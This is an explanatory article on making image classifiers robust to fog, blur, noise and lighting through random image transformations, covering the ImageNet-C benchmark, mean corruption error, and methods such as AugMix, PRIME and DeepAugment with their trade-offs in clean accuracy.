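# Random image transformations as a defence against weather, blur and lighting in image classifiers, and their cost in clean accuracy

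## What corruptions do to an image classifier, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "goldfinch". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it labelled photographs and compute a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. They adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeat this many times over the whole collection. The trained classifier is usually judged by its clean accuracy, the share of undistorted test images, none of them used in training, that it labels correctly.

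A classifier that is accurate on clean images may still do poorly in snow, fog, blur or poor light. A common defence is to alter images at random, usually during training and sometimes at prediction, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. This often improves accuracy on corrupted images but can lower it on clean ones.

Camera-based systems have failed in poor visibility outside the laboratory. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that ended the first stage of the inquiry, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired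 its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The inquiry continues, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions. The defect is so far only alleged, and driving software does much more than label pictures, but the suspected weakness, vision that degrades in ordinary bad conditions, is the one that researchers study in classifiers.

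A corruption is a distortion that degrades an image but leaves its content recognisable, such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise or low contrast. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) includes all such distortions that can occur during image capture, storage and processing. It adds that nobody has formally described the full set, which is one reason why researchers can't simply train a classifier on every corruption.

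Adversarial perturbations are something else. An attacker computes them, often as changes too small to see, to fool one particular classifier, whereas fog is the same fog whichever network receives the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, they define corruption robustness as

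$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the probability of a correct label, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that survives the most damaging change within a small budget. The two can come apart. Hendrycks and Dietterich examined a defence that attackers had already defeated, and found that it still cut by 41% the rate at which small everyday changes flipped a network's prediction.

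Corruptions also differ from changes in what the picture shows. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a chair lying on its side are unusual images, but both can be sharp. Researchers test these cases with separate collections such as ImageNet-R, which holds around 30,000 artistic and other renditions of familiar objects (*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, 2026). *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points to a practical advantage of corruption tests. Each corrupted image has a clean original, unlike the images in a sketch collection, so a fall in accuracy measures only the effect of the corruption.

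### The ImageNet-C benchmark

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups and ran each at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive, which produced 75 distorted versions of each photograph. Each group also has one extra corruption that researchers can use to tune a method without tuning it on the test itself.

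| Group | Test corruptions | For validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Frost is ice on a lens or window. Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies, but Wang and colleagues group it with digital changes, so group averages do not always match between papers. Where possible, the programs also vary a corruption from image to image, for example by giving each picture its own fog cloud.

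Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to disclose it if they do. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles distortions that nobody foresaw, and a network trained on the benchmark's fog may do well on that fog but still fail on an unforeseen distortion. A corruption used in neither training nor tuning is called a held-out corruption.

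The rule permits cropping, mirroring and other distortions, and gives uniform noise as an example. Modas and colleagues interpreted the rule more strictly and left random noise out of their training method, on the grounds that most benchmarks disallow it. Two papers can therefore both claim to follow the rule even if one trains on distortions much more similar to the test corruptions than the other does.

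Hendrycks and Dietterich also made corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, on which experiments need far less computation. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C use the same 15 corruptions at the same five levels, and the download includes the four extra corruptions. All these images are synthetic, so results on them don't establish how well a classifier handles real weather and real cameras. The 15 corruptions also don't cover every kind of distortion, so other researchers later built ImageNet-C-bar from distortions that look unlike the originals.

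### From error rates to mean corruption error

The plainest score is corrupted accuracy: the share of corrupted test images that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over corruption types and severities. Many papers report mean corruption error (mCE) instead, where lower is better. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

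$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE^f_c .$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier's error rates in fog, from severity 1 to 5, are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65%, which sum to 220, and that AlexNet's sum to 400. The classifier's corruption error for fog is then 220/400, or 55%. If its error rates under brightness changes are 25, 26, 28, 32 and 39%, which sum to 150, and AlexNet's sum to 250, its corruption error for brightness is 60%. The mCE is the mean of the two, 57.5%. The classifier makes more mistakes in fog, but its corruption error is higher for brightness because AlexNet makes fewer mistakes under brightness changes than in fog.

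Without the division, the same classifier's average error is 37%, so its accuracy on corrupted images is 63%. Its mCE of 57.5% is therefore not the percentage of corrupted images it gets wrong.

Papers use the name mCE for both numbers, so an mCE means little unless the reader knows its divisor. Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026), in *ODF-Net*, define it as 100 minus corrupted accuracy and warn that their values are not comparable with the AlexNet version. Modas and colleagues mix conventions in one set of results. Their mCE for CIFAR is a plain error rate. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their standard network scores exactly 100 because it serves as its own baseline. On full ImageNet, their standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7, the same figure that Hendrycks and Dietterich obtained with AlexNet as the divisor. Wang and colleagues leave the baseline unspecified and write mCE as a fraction,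 where a value above 1 is worse than the baseline.

The division is needed because severity 3 of one corruption need not be as hard as severity 3 of another. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each level of the ImageNet-C corruptions moves an image from its original. The steps between levels were uneven, and for some corruptions the measured distortion did not even rise steadily. Two programs both called "Gaussian blur" also blur by different amounts at the same level. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) calibrated six new corruptions against the ImageNet-C levels, but its severity 5 was still often harsher than the original. Severity numbers are therefore useful for comparing levels of a single corruption, such as fog, but not much use for comparing fog with blur.

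Even measured distortion poorly predicts how many mistakes a model will make. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On average, a drastic darkening of the image lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest glass blur, hardly noticeable to a person, lowered it by 8.1. Dividing by AlexNet's errors corrects for such differences only if the corruptions that are hard for a 2012 network are also hard for the model under test, and that assumption seems less safe every year.

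A second problem with mCE is that a classifier can lower it just by making fewer errors on all images, clean and corrupted alike. This matters for any method that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Suppose that the invented classifier has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet one of 44%. In fog the classifier's extra errors sum to 220 − 120 = 100 and AlexNet's to 400 − 220 = 180, a ratio of 56%. Under brightness changes both sums are 30 and the ratio is 100%, so the classifier deteriorates as much as AlexNet does, and its apparent advantage on brightness came entirely from its better clean accuracy.

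Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer reference network, has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE is 105%. By that measure, several years of progress in network design had made classifiers more accurate without reducing the accuracy they lost to corruption.

### How much accuracy corruptions cost

A standard ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs but only 38.1% of corrupted ones, according to Modas and colleagues. Most researchers working on random transformations measure their gains against this baseline.

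Average corrupted accuracy can conceal large differences between corruptions. Patel and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 86.3% clean and 70.2% corrupted accuracy. Accuracy was 84.2% under brightness changes, close to the clean figure, but only 52.3% under glass blur. Results also vary between studies. Modas and colleagues report 95.0% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-18 on the same dataset, almost nine points higher than Patel and colleagues. Methods are therefore best compared when one team trained them all in the same way.

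The ResNet-50 figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a seven-billion-parameter model that learns from unlabelled images, gives results for several recent large networks. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
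| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |

The paper cites Hendrycks and Dietterich for its mCE, so the values in the column should be comparable. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% corresponds to an average error of 61.9%. At the same ratio, DINOv3's mCE of 19.6% would correspond to an error of roughly 16%, or about 84% accuracy on corrupted images. That would be about four points below its clean accuracy, compared with a drop of 38 points for ResNet-50.

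The lower rows also show that neither high clean accuracy nor a large network guarantees robustness. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its mCE is about 50% higher. The largest network in the table has the worst mCE of the four recent ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found, across many pretrained networks, that large models gained negligible robustness for the extra computation.

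The low numbers need cautious interpretation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, report that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and CLIP, an earlier model from OpenAI, on 400 million images with captions. Such large collections must contain many foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures, so it is doubtful that the test corruptions are held out for these models in the sense Hendrycks and Dietterich intended.

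Corruptions still reduce the accuracy of newer models. Liu and colleagues found that glass blur lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models and found that, in the more visual of two tests, they answered 85 to 91% of questions correctly on clean images but lost up to 34 points when the images were crudely resized.

### Random transformations in symbols

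Applying a transformation $g$ to an image $x$ produces the image $T_g(x)$. Here $g$ specifies the operations, their order and the strength of each. A random transformation draws a new $g$ for each image from a transformation distribution $p(g \mid \phi)$, where $\phi$ contains the distribution's settings. If the only operation is rotation, $g$ is an angle and $\phi$ may be a single number that limits it. With $\phi = 15°$, the angles might be drawn uniformly between −15° and 15°. With more operations, $\phi$ also specifies which are allowed, how often each is used, how strong they may be and how many are applied in a row.

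All of this has to be chosen, because ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ but not $\phi$.

The test corruptions fit the same notation. Saxena and colleagues define most of theirs as random transformations with a severity setting. But a benchmark's makers fix its distribution in advance, and nobody may train on it, so whoever picks $\phi$ has to prepare the classifier for that distribution by training it on a different one.

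The most common use of random transformations is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images with their labels kept. The network's parameters then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g \mid \phi)}\big[\,L(f_\theta(T_g(x)),\, y)\,\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss. The label $y$ stays the same whatever $g$ does to the picture. That is reasonable for a slight blur and wrong for a half-turn of a handwritten 6. Once training is over the classifier receives its images unaltered, and a prediction costs no more than it did before.

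At prediction time the procedure is different. The classifier receives several altered copies of one test image, and its outputs are averaged:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_\theta(T_{g_k}(x)), \qquad g_k \sim p(g \mid \phi).$$

This needs no retraining, so it works with a network that somebody else has built. However, each prediction takes $K$ runs of the network instead of the usual one.

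## How random transformations are built and combined

### Single operations

Many methods take their list of operations from *AutoAugment* (2018), which used operations from PIL, a Python image library, and divided each operation's range into ten evenly spaced strengths. *Deep AutoAugment* (2022) lists the usual ranges.

| Operation | Effect | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns the image | −30° to 30° |
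| Shear | Slants it horizontally or vertically | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Shift | Moves it horizontally or vertically | Up to 45% of its size |
| Brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness | Multiplies the property by a factor | 0.1 to 1.9 (1 changes nothing) |
| Posterise | Reduces the number of shades | 4 to 8 bits per colour |
| Solarise | Inverts values above a threshold | Threshold from 0 to 256 |
| Cutout | Blanks out a square | 16 pixels on CIFAR, 60 on ImageNet |

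Rotations, shears and shifts leave empty areas at the edges, which need a fill colour. These transformations also need a rule for computing pixel values at positions between the original pixels. A few operations, such as inverting all the colours, have no adjustable strength.

These ranges are conventions and differ between implementations. *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*, from the widely used PyTorch software library, limits rotations to 30° in AutoAugment but allows up to 135° in TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength. Readers therefore need the range to know how far a "random rotation" may turn an image.

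Blur and noise have settings of their own. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the width of that neighbourhood is its strength. Noise adds a random amount to each colour value. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, measure its strength as a distance between the original $x$ and the noisy image $x'$:

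$$\|x-x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The number $p$ determines how the change spreads over the picture. When $p$ is infinite, only the largest change counts, so noise of strength $\varepsilon$ adds a uniform random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each value. For $p=0$, the researchers set a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the values to the minimum or maximum, which looks like scattered dead pixels.

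They then trained a DenseNet, another standard network design, on CIFAR-100 with different kinds of noise. Trained without noise, it reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 53.8% on corruptions other than noise. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.04, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, lowered these figures to 71.1% and 53.0%. Choosing randomly among three kinds of noise, each at ten strengths, gave 74.0% and 58.3%. Variety mattered more than the particular noise, and the methods below are all designed to produce it systematically.

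### AugMix

The obvious way to get more variety is to apply several operations in a row. The trouble, as Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, point out, is that a long chain of operations soon degrades the image and takes it far from anything a camera would record. Their method keeps the chains short and blends the results:

1. Draw $k$ chains, normally three. Each has one to three operations, and every operation gets a random strength.
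2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the original image $x$.
3. Draw weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that add up to 1, and blend the copies pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x), \qquad x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

The weights $w$ are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1, and $m$ is drawn from its two-number version, the Beta distribution. A single setting $\alpha$ controls both. At the default $\alpha=1$, every combination of weights is equally likely. A larger $\alpha$ makes the weights more equal, while a smaller one tends to give most of the weight to a single image.

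Take a photograph of a goldfinch, 224 pixels wide, and the default strengths in PyTorch, which come from the lowest three of the ten steps. Suppose the program draws these chains:

- Chain 1: rotate by 6.7°, then solarise at a threshold of 198.
- Chain 2: shift left by 16 pixels.
- Chain 3: posterise to 4 bits, then shear by 0.033.

At one point in the original, the red value is 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. In chain 1, the rotation brings a value of 210 to that point, and solarising inverts it to 255 − 210 = 45. In chain 2, the shift brings a value of 180. In chain 3, the shear brings a value of 150, which posterising rounds down to 144. If the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the blend is 22.5 + 36 + 43.2 = 101.7. With $m = 0.4$, the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 101.7, or about 141. The same weights apply everywhere, so the bird remains visible at 40% strength beneath three fainter, slightly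 displaced copies.

AugMix users must therefore choose the operations, their strength ranges, the number and length of the chains, and $\alpha$. Hendrycks and colleagues varied several of these settings on ImageNet and found that the mCE hardly changed. To keep the test corruptions out of training, they removed brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness and Cutout from the AutoAugment list and added no blur or noise, which left nine operations. PyTorch's version of AugMix includes brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness by default. Anyone who reports an ImageNet-C score after training with that default has trained on operations similar to the test corruptions.

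Blending accounts for part of the benefit. With standard training, a Wide ResNet, a broader relative of ResNet, classified 73.1% of the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C correctly. Applying one random chain per image raised this accuracy to 83.0%, and blending several chains raised it to 86.9%. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for differently transformed copies of an image, raised it to 88.8%. More blending does not always help, and combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different photographs and their labels, lowered accuracy to 86.7%.

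### PRIME

AugMix takes its operations from a software library. In PRIME, Modas and colleagues replaced them with three families of random change, each defined by a formula with two settings, $\sigma$ for strength and $K$ for smoothness (a larger $K$ allows finer detail, so the change is less smooth). Below, $x(r)$ is the colour at position $r=(r_1,r_2)$, with positions and colours scaled from 0 to 1. $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

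The first family consists of random filters:

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega'), \qquad \omega'_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

A filter is a small $K \times K$ grid of numbers, called weights. Convolution, written $*$, slides the grid over the image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. The grid $\delta$ leaves the image unchanged, and the random numbers $\omega'$ alter it. The filter tends to blur the image when neighbouring weights have the same sign, and to exaggerate edges when their signs differ.

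The second family moves pixels around:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x(r + \tau'(r)), \qquad \tau'(r) = \sum_{i^2+j^2 \le K^2} \beta_{ij}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2),$$

with $\beta_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2/(i^2+j^2))$. The displacement is a sum of waves. Dividing the variance by $i^2+j^2$ makes fine ripples weaker than broad ones, so the picture bends smoothly, like a reflection in uneven glass. Every sine is zero at the border, where nothing moves.

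The third changes colours:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \odot \sin(\pi n\,x(r)), \qquad \beta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I_3).$$

This is a random curve that maps each shade to a new one, with separate coefficients for red, green and blue ($\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel). The sines are zero at 0 and 1, so the darkest and brightest values stay fixed. Here the fine waves are as strong as the broad ones, because Modas and colleagues found that weakening the fine waves made the change almost invisible.

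The normal distributions follow from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. The principle is to choose, among all distributions that satisfy some stated constraints, the one with the largest entropy, because any other choice would build in a further assumption. For filters the constraint is the expected size of the disturbance, $\mathbb{E}\|\omega'\|_2^2 = K^2\sigma^2$. This also limits the expected damage to the image, since

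$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \omega(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|x\|_1^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega'\|_2^2 .$$

Under that constraint alone, the maximum-entropy distribution makes the $K^2$ entries independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The derivations for displacements and colour curves are similar, but they also require the borders and the extreme shades, respectively, to stay fixed.

The argument determines the shape of each distribution once somebody has supplied $K$ and $\sigma$, but it gives no value for either. Modas and colleagues mostly chose these by looking at transformed images and allowing as much distortion as they could while the content stayed recognisable. For displacements they followed limits from earlier work, which prevent one part of the picture from folding over another. Modas and colleagues list the main values in their supplement:

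| Family | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | $K=3$, $\sigma$ up to 4 | $K=3$, $\sigma$ up to 4 |
| Displacements | $K=100$ | $K=500$ |
| Colour curves | $K=10$, $\sigma$ up to 0.01 | $K=500$, $\sigma$ up to 0.05 |

To save memory on ImageNet, the colour curve uses only 20 consecutive waves, from a random starting point. At full strength, the curve typically moves a shade by about 0.16, or 40 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. The settings for CIFAR, whose images are much smaller, move it by about 6 steps.

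PRIME then combines the families much as AugMix does. It makes three copies of the image and transforms each in three steps. At each step it picks a filter, a displacement, a colour curve or no change, with equal probability, and draws a new strength $\sigma$ from the permitted range. Strictly, because $\sigma$ varies, the overall mixture no longer has maximum entropy for its average strength. PRIME then blends the three copies and the original with Dirichlet weights. The original makes up a quarter of the result on average, compared with half in AugMix. Modas and colleagues found that changing the strength range trades clean accuracy against accuracy on corrupted images.

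Some blends look like the corruptions in the test. In the supplement, a filtered image blended with the original resembles frost or fog, and displaced copies resemble glass blur. PRIME adds no random noise, yet a colour-altered image blended with the original resembles shot noise, probably because $K$ is high. A digital photograph usually has only 256 levels per colour, so a curve with hundreds of waves gives neighbouring shades almost unrelated changes, and a smooth sky becomes speckled.

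*HybridAugment++* (2023), which presents a rival method, argues that because of this resemblance PRIME may break, perhaps inadvertently, the rule against training on test corruptions. It also objects, correctly, that PRIME needs tuning by hand for each dataset. The first objection applies to AugMix as well, since Modas and colleagues show that shifted copies laid over an original look like defocus blur. I would not call this a breach, because neither method uses the benchmark's own programs, but the test corruptions are more familiar to these networks than a strict reading of "held-out" implies.

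### DeepAugment

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a neural network that takes an image and returns an image. It uses two existing networks: EDSR, which turns small images into sharper, larger ones, and CAE, which compresses images and reconstructs them. These networks normally return a faithful image. DeepAugment damages them first, for example by setting some of their weights to zero or reversing their signs, and also disturbs the signals passing between their layers. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears or textures that would be hard to write down as a formula.

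Before each image, there is a 5% chance that the procedure redraws the damage to the weights, so one damaged network handles 20 images on average. It redraws the disturbances to the signals for every image. The settings are the networks, the list of disturbances, the layers that receive them and the redraw probability. No single number controls the strength. Hendrycks and colleagues say they did not choose the disturbances carefully.

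Each network processes the whole training set once, and the classifier then trains on the originals and both distorted sets. The distorted copies are therefore the same in every pass through the data, whereas AugMix and PRIME make new ones each time. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 64.0% with EDSR alone, to 67.0% with CAE alone, and to 60.4% with both.

DeepAugment's benefit may not depend on EDSR and CAE having already learned what photographs look like. A variant named Noise2Net passes images through a small network with random, untrained weights, computing $x + \varepsilon f(x)$ in each of four blocks, where $\varepsilon$ is a strength drawn between 0.375 and 0.75. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, it lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 57.6%, about the same as the 57.8% with EDSR and CAE together. It is also fast enough to make new distortions during training.

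### Stylised and synthetic images

Style transfer gives a photograph the colours and textures of a painting while keeping the shapes. A common method, adaptive instance normalisation, works on the features that a trained network extracts from the two pictures. It rescales each channel of the photograph's features $c$ to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}$ of the same channel in the painting's features $s$:

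$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s) = \mathrm{sd}(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\mathrm{sd}(c)} + \mu(s).$$

A second network, the decoder, turns the result back into an image. A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far the features move from the photograph's values towards the restyled ones.

A classifier trained on such images can't rely on texture, because the texture no longer matches the label. In the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs and stylised copies together. Its mCE fell from 80.6 to 73.3%, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 76.1 to 72.8%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports a much larger drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 69.5 to 54.4%.

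*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) combined style transfer with synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The researchers reasoned that such a generator draws good shapes but slightly wrong textures, which style transfer replaces anyway. They used a million synthetic images and 1,000 paintings, together with TrivialAugment. The method requires choosing the share of synthetic images in training (they settled on about half) and the probability and strength of stylisation for real and synthetic images separately. Synthetic images worked best when stylised more often than real ones, but at a strength drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.

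The results for a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, show how much each ingredient contributed.

| Added to training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Stylisation | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Synthetic images | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Stylisation and synthetic images | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| All three | 73.1 | 48.0 |

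Synthetic images raised clean accuracy the most, while stylisation mainly helped with corruptions. TrivialAugment alone did as well on corrupted images as the other two together, without needing a generator or a style-transfer network. The comparison somewhat favours TrivialAugment, because its standard list of transformations includes brightness and contrast changes, which are also test corruptions.

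Stylising the synthetic pictures made them less realistic by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images. On CIFAR-100 the distance rose from 3.3 with no stylisation to 13.1 with half the pictures stylised, yet accuracy on corrupted images was highest at that point. Realism therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether an image is useful for training.

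After longer training, and with some extra noise and erased patches on the CIFAR sets, the best versions reached accuracies on corrupted images of 93.5% on CIFAR-10, 74.9% on CIFAR-100 and about 50% on TinyImageNet. NoisyMix, a strong earlier method that combines AugMix with noise and a consistency loss, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3%. Each pass through the data took about 2.7 times as long as in standard training. Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning was biased because the generator had learned from the same images they set aside for validation, which probably made synthetic images look more useful than they are. They did not test the method on full-size ImageNet.

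### The methods compared on ImageNet

Modas and colleagues compared the main methods on full ImageNet with ResNet-50. The "without noise" column below is the average of the separate results in their supplement for the 12 corruptions other than Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Corrupted, without noise (%) | mCE (%) | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
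| Standard | 76.1 | 38.1 | 42.3 | 76.7 | No |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 65.3 | Yes |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 60.4 | No |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 57.5 | No |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 53.6 | Yes |
| DeepAugment with PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 51.3 | No |

The 38.1% reported for the standard network is probably an error. The supplement gives 39.2%, which agrees with its results for each severity level, so the gains over standard training are about one percentage point smaller than they appear.

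Used alone, all three methods improved accuracy on corrupted images by at least nine points without lowering clean accuracy. The two combinations did better on corrupted images but were slightly less accurate than the standard network on clean ones. PRIME outperformed AugMix even though AugMix used a consistency loss, which Modas and colleagues left out of PRIME on ImageNet to save computation.

Much of PRIME's lead, however, comes from noise. It more than doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise, from 29.3 to 61.9%, and the three noise corruptions account for over 40% of its total gain. Without them, its lead over AugMix shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.9, and the two combinations perform almost equally. PRIME also improved accuracy in bad weather, but unevenly, from 32.5 to 47.4% in snow and only from 45.4 to 54.1% in fog. Under motion blur, AugMix was more accurate than PRIME, at 53.5% compared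 with 48.4%.

The training also differed. The standard, AugMix and DeepAugment networks came from a public collection, while Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for another 100 passes, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. That difference alone could explain a gap of a point or two between methods.

### Results since PRIME

Later work has mostly added to these constructions. *HybridAugment++* reports better results than PRIME on CIFAR but worse ones on ImageNet-C. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) adds regular wave patterns to training images on top of PRIME, AugMix or TrivialAugment. This lowered the error at every severity, with the clearest gains again on noise. *PushPull-Net* (2024) changes the network's filters instead of the images. Combined with PRIME, it lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 49.95%, slightly better than DeepAugment with PRIME. The much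 larger DINOv3 has since reached an mCE of 19.6%, so for anyone free to choose the network, that choice now matters more than which of these methods they use.

Researchers are still working on the older recipes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, and traces how later methods extended AugMix's blending to styles, displacements and frequencies. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding impulse noise to AugMix lowered the error on each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions by 0.5 to 1.9 points. But impulse noise is itself one of the 15, and the networks trained with AugMix alone were weak, mislabelling at least 72% of the images under every corruption.

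## Why training on random transformations helps against unseen corruptions

Networks trained with AugMix classify foggy, noisy and blurred images more accurately, even though AugMix contains no fog, noise or blur. The reason isn't obvious, because the networks train on images altered in other ways, such as by shifting or recolouring, and nothing in the training loss rewards accuracy on foggy images.

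Early experiments suggested that training on some distortions hardly helps against others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes and trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion, but on the others it was usually little better than a standard network and sometimes worse. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people, yet a network trained on it performed at chance level on uniform noise. Transfer was still poor when two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of these noises. They correctly classified only 11 to 14% of images with the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise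 exceeds 70%.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. Its accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3 to 47.1%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1 to 75.9%. Accuracy rose from 27 to 38% under glass blur and from 45 to 55% under pixelation, but fell from 46 to 44% in fog.

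Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study, by Geirhos and colleagues, used far more severe noise. Rusak and colleagues' own best noise was also strong, with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. But Geirhos and colleagues had first converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, which made it much harder to see through the noise. Rusak and colleagues' use of clean images and a pretrained network probably helped too. Training on a transformation can therefore help against unseen corruptions, but whether it does depends on the transformation, its strength and the corruption, and a good explanation has to account for the failures too.

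### Resemblance between transformations and corruptions

Training on random transformations may help because some of the transformed images resemble the unseen corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on a single kind of operation, blending the transformed copies of each image as in AugMix. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Geometric operations such as shifts improved accuracy considerably, but colour changes did not improve it. This is probably because blending several shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur.

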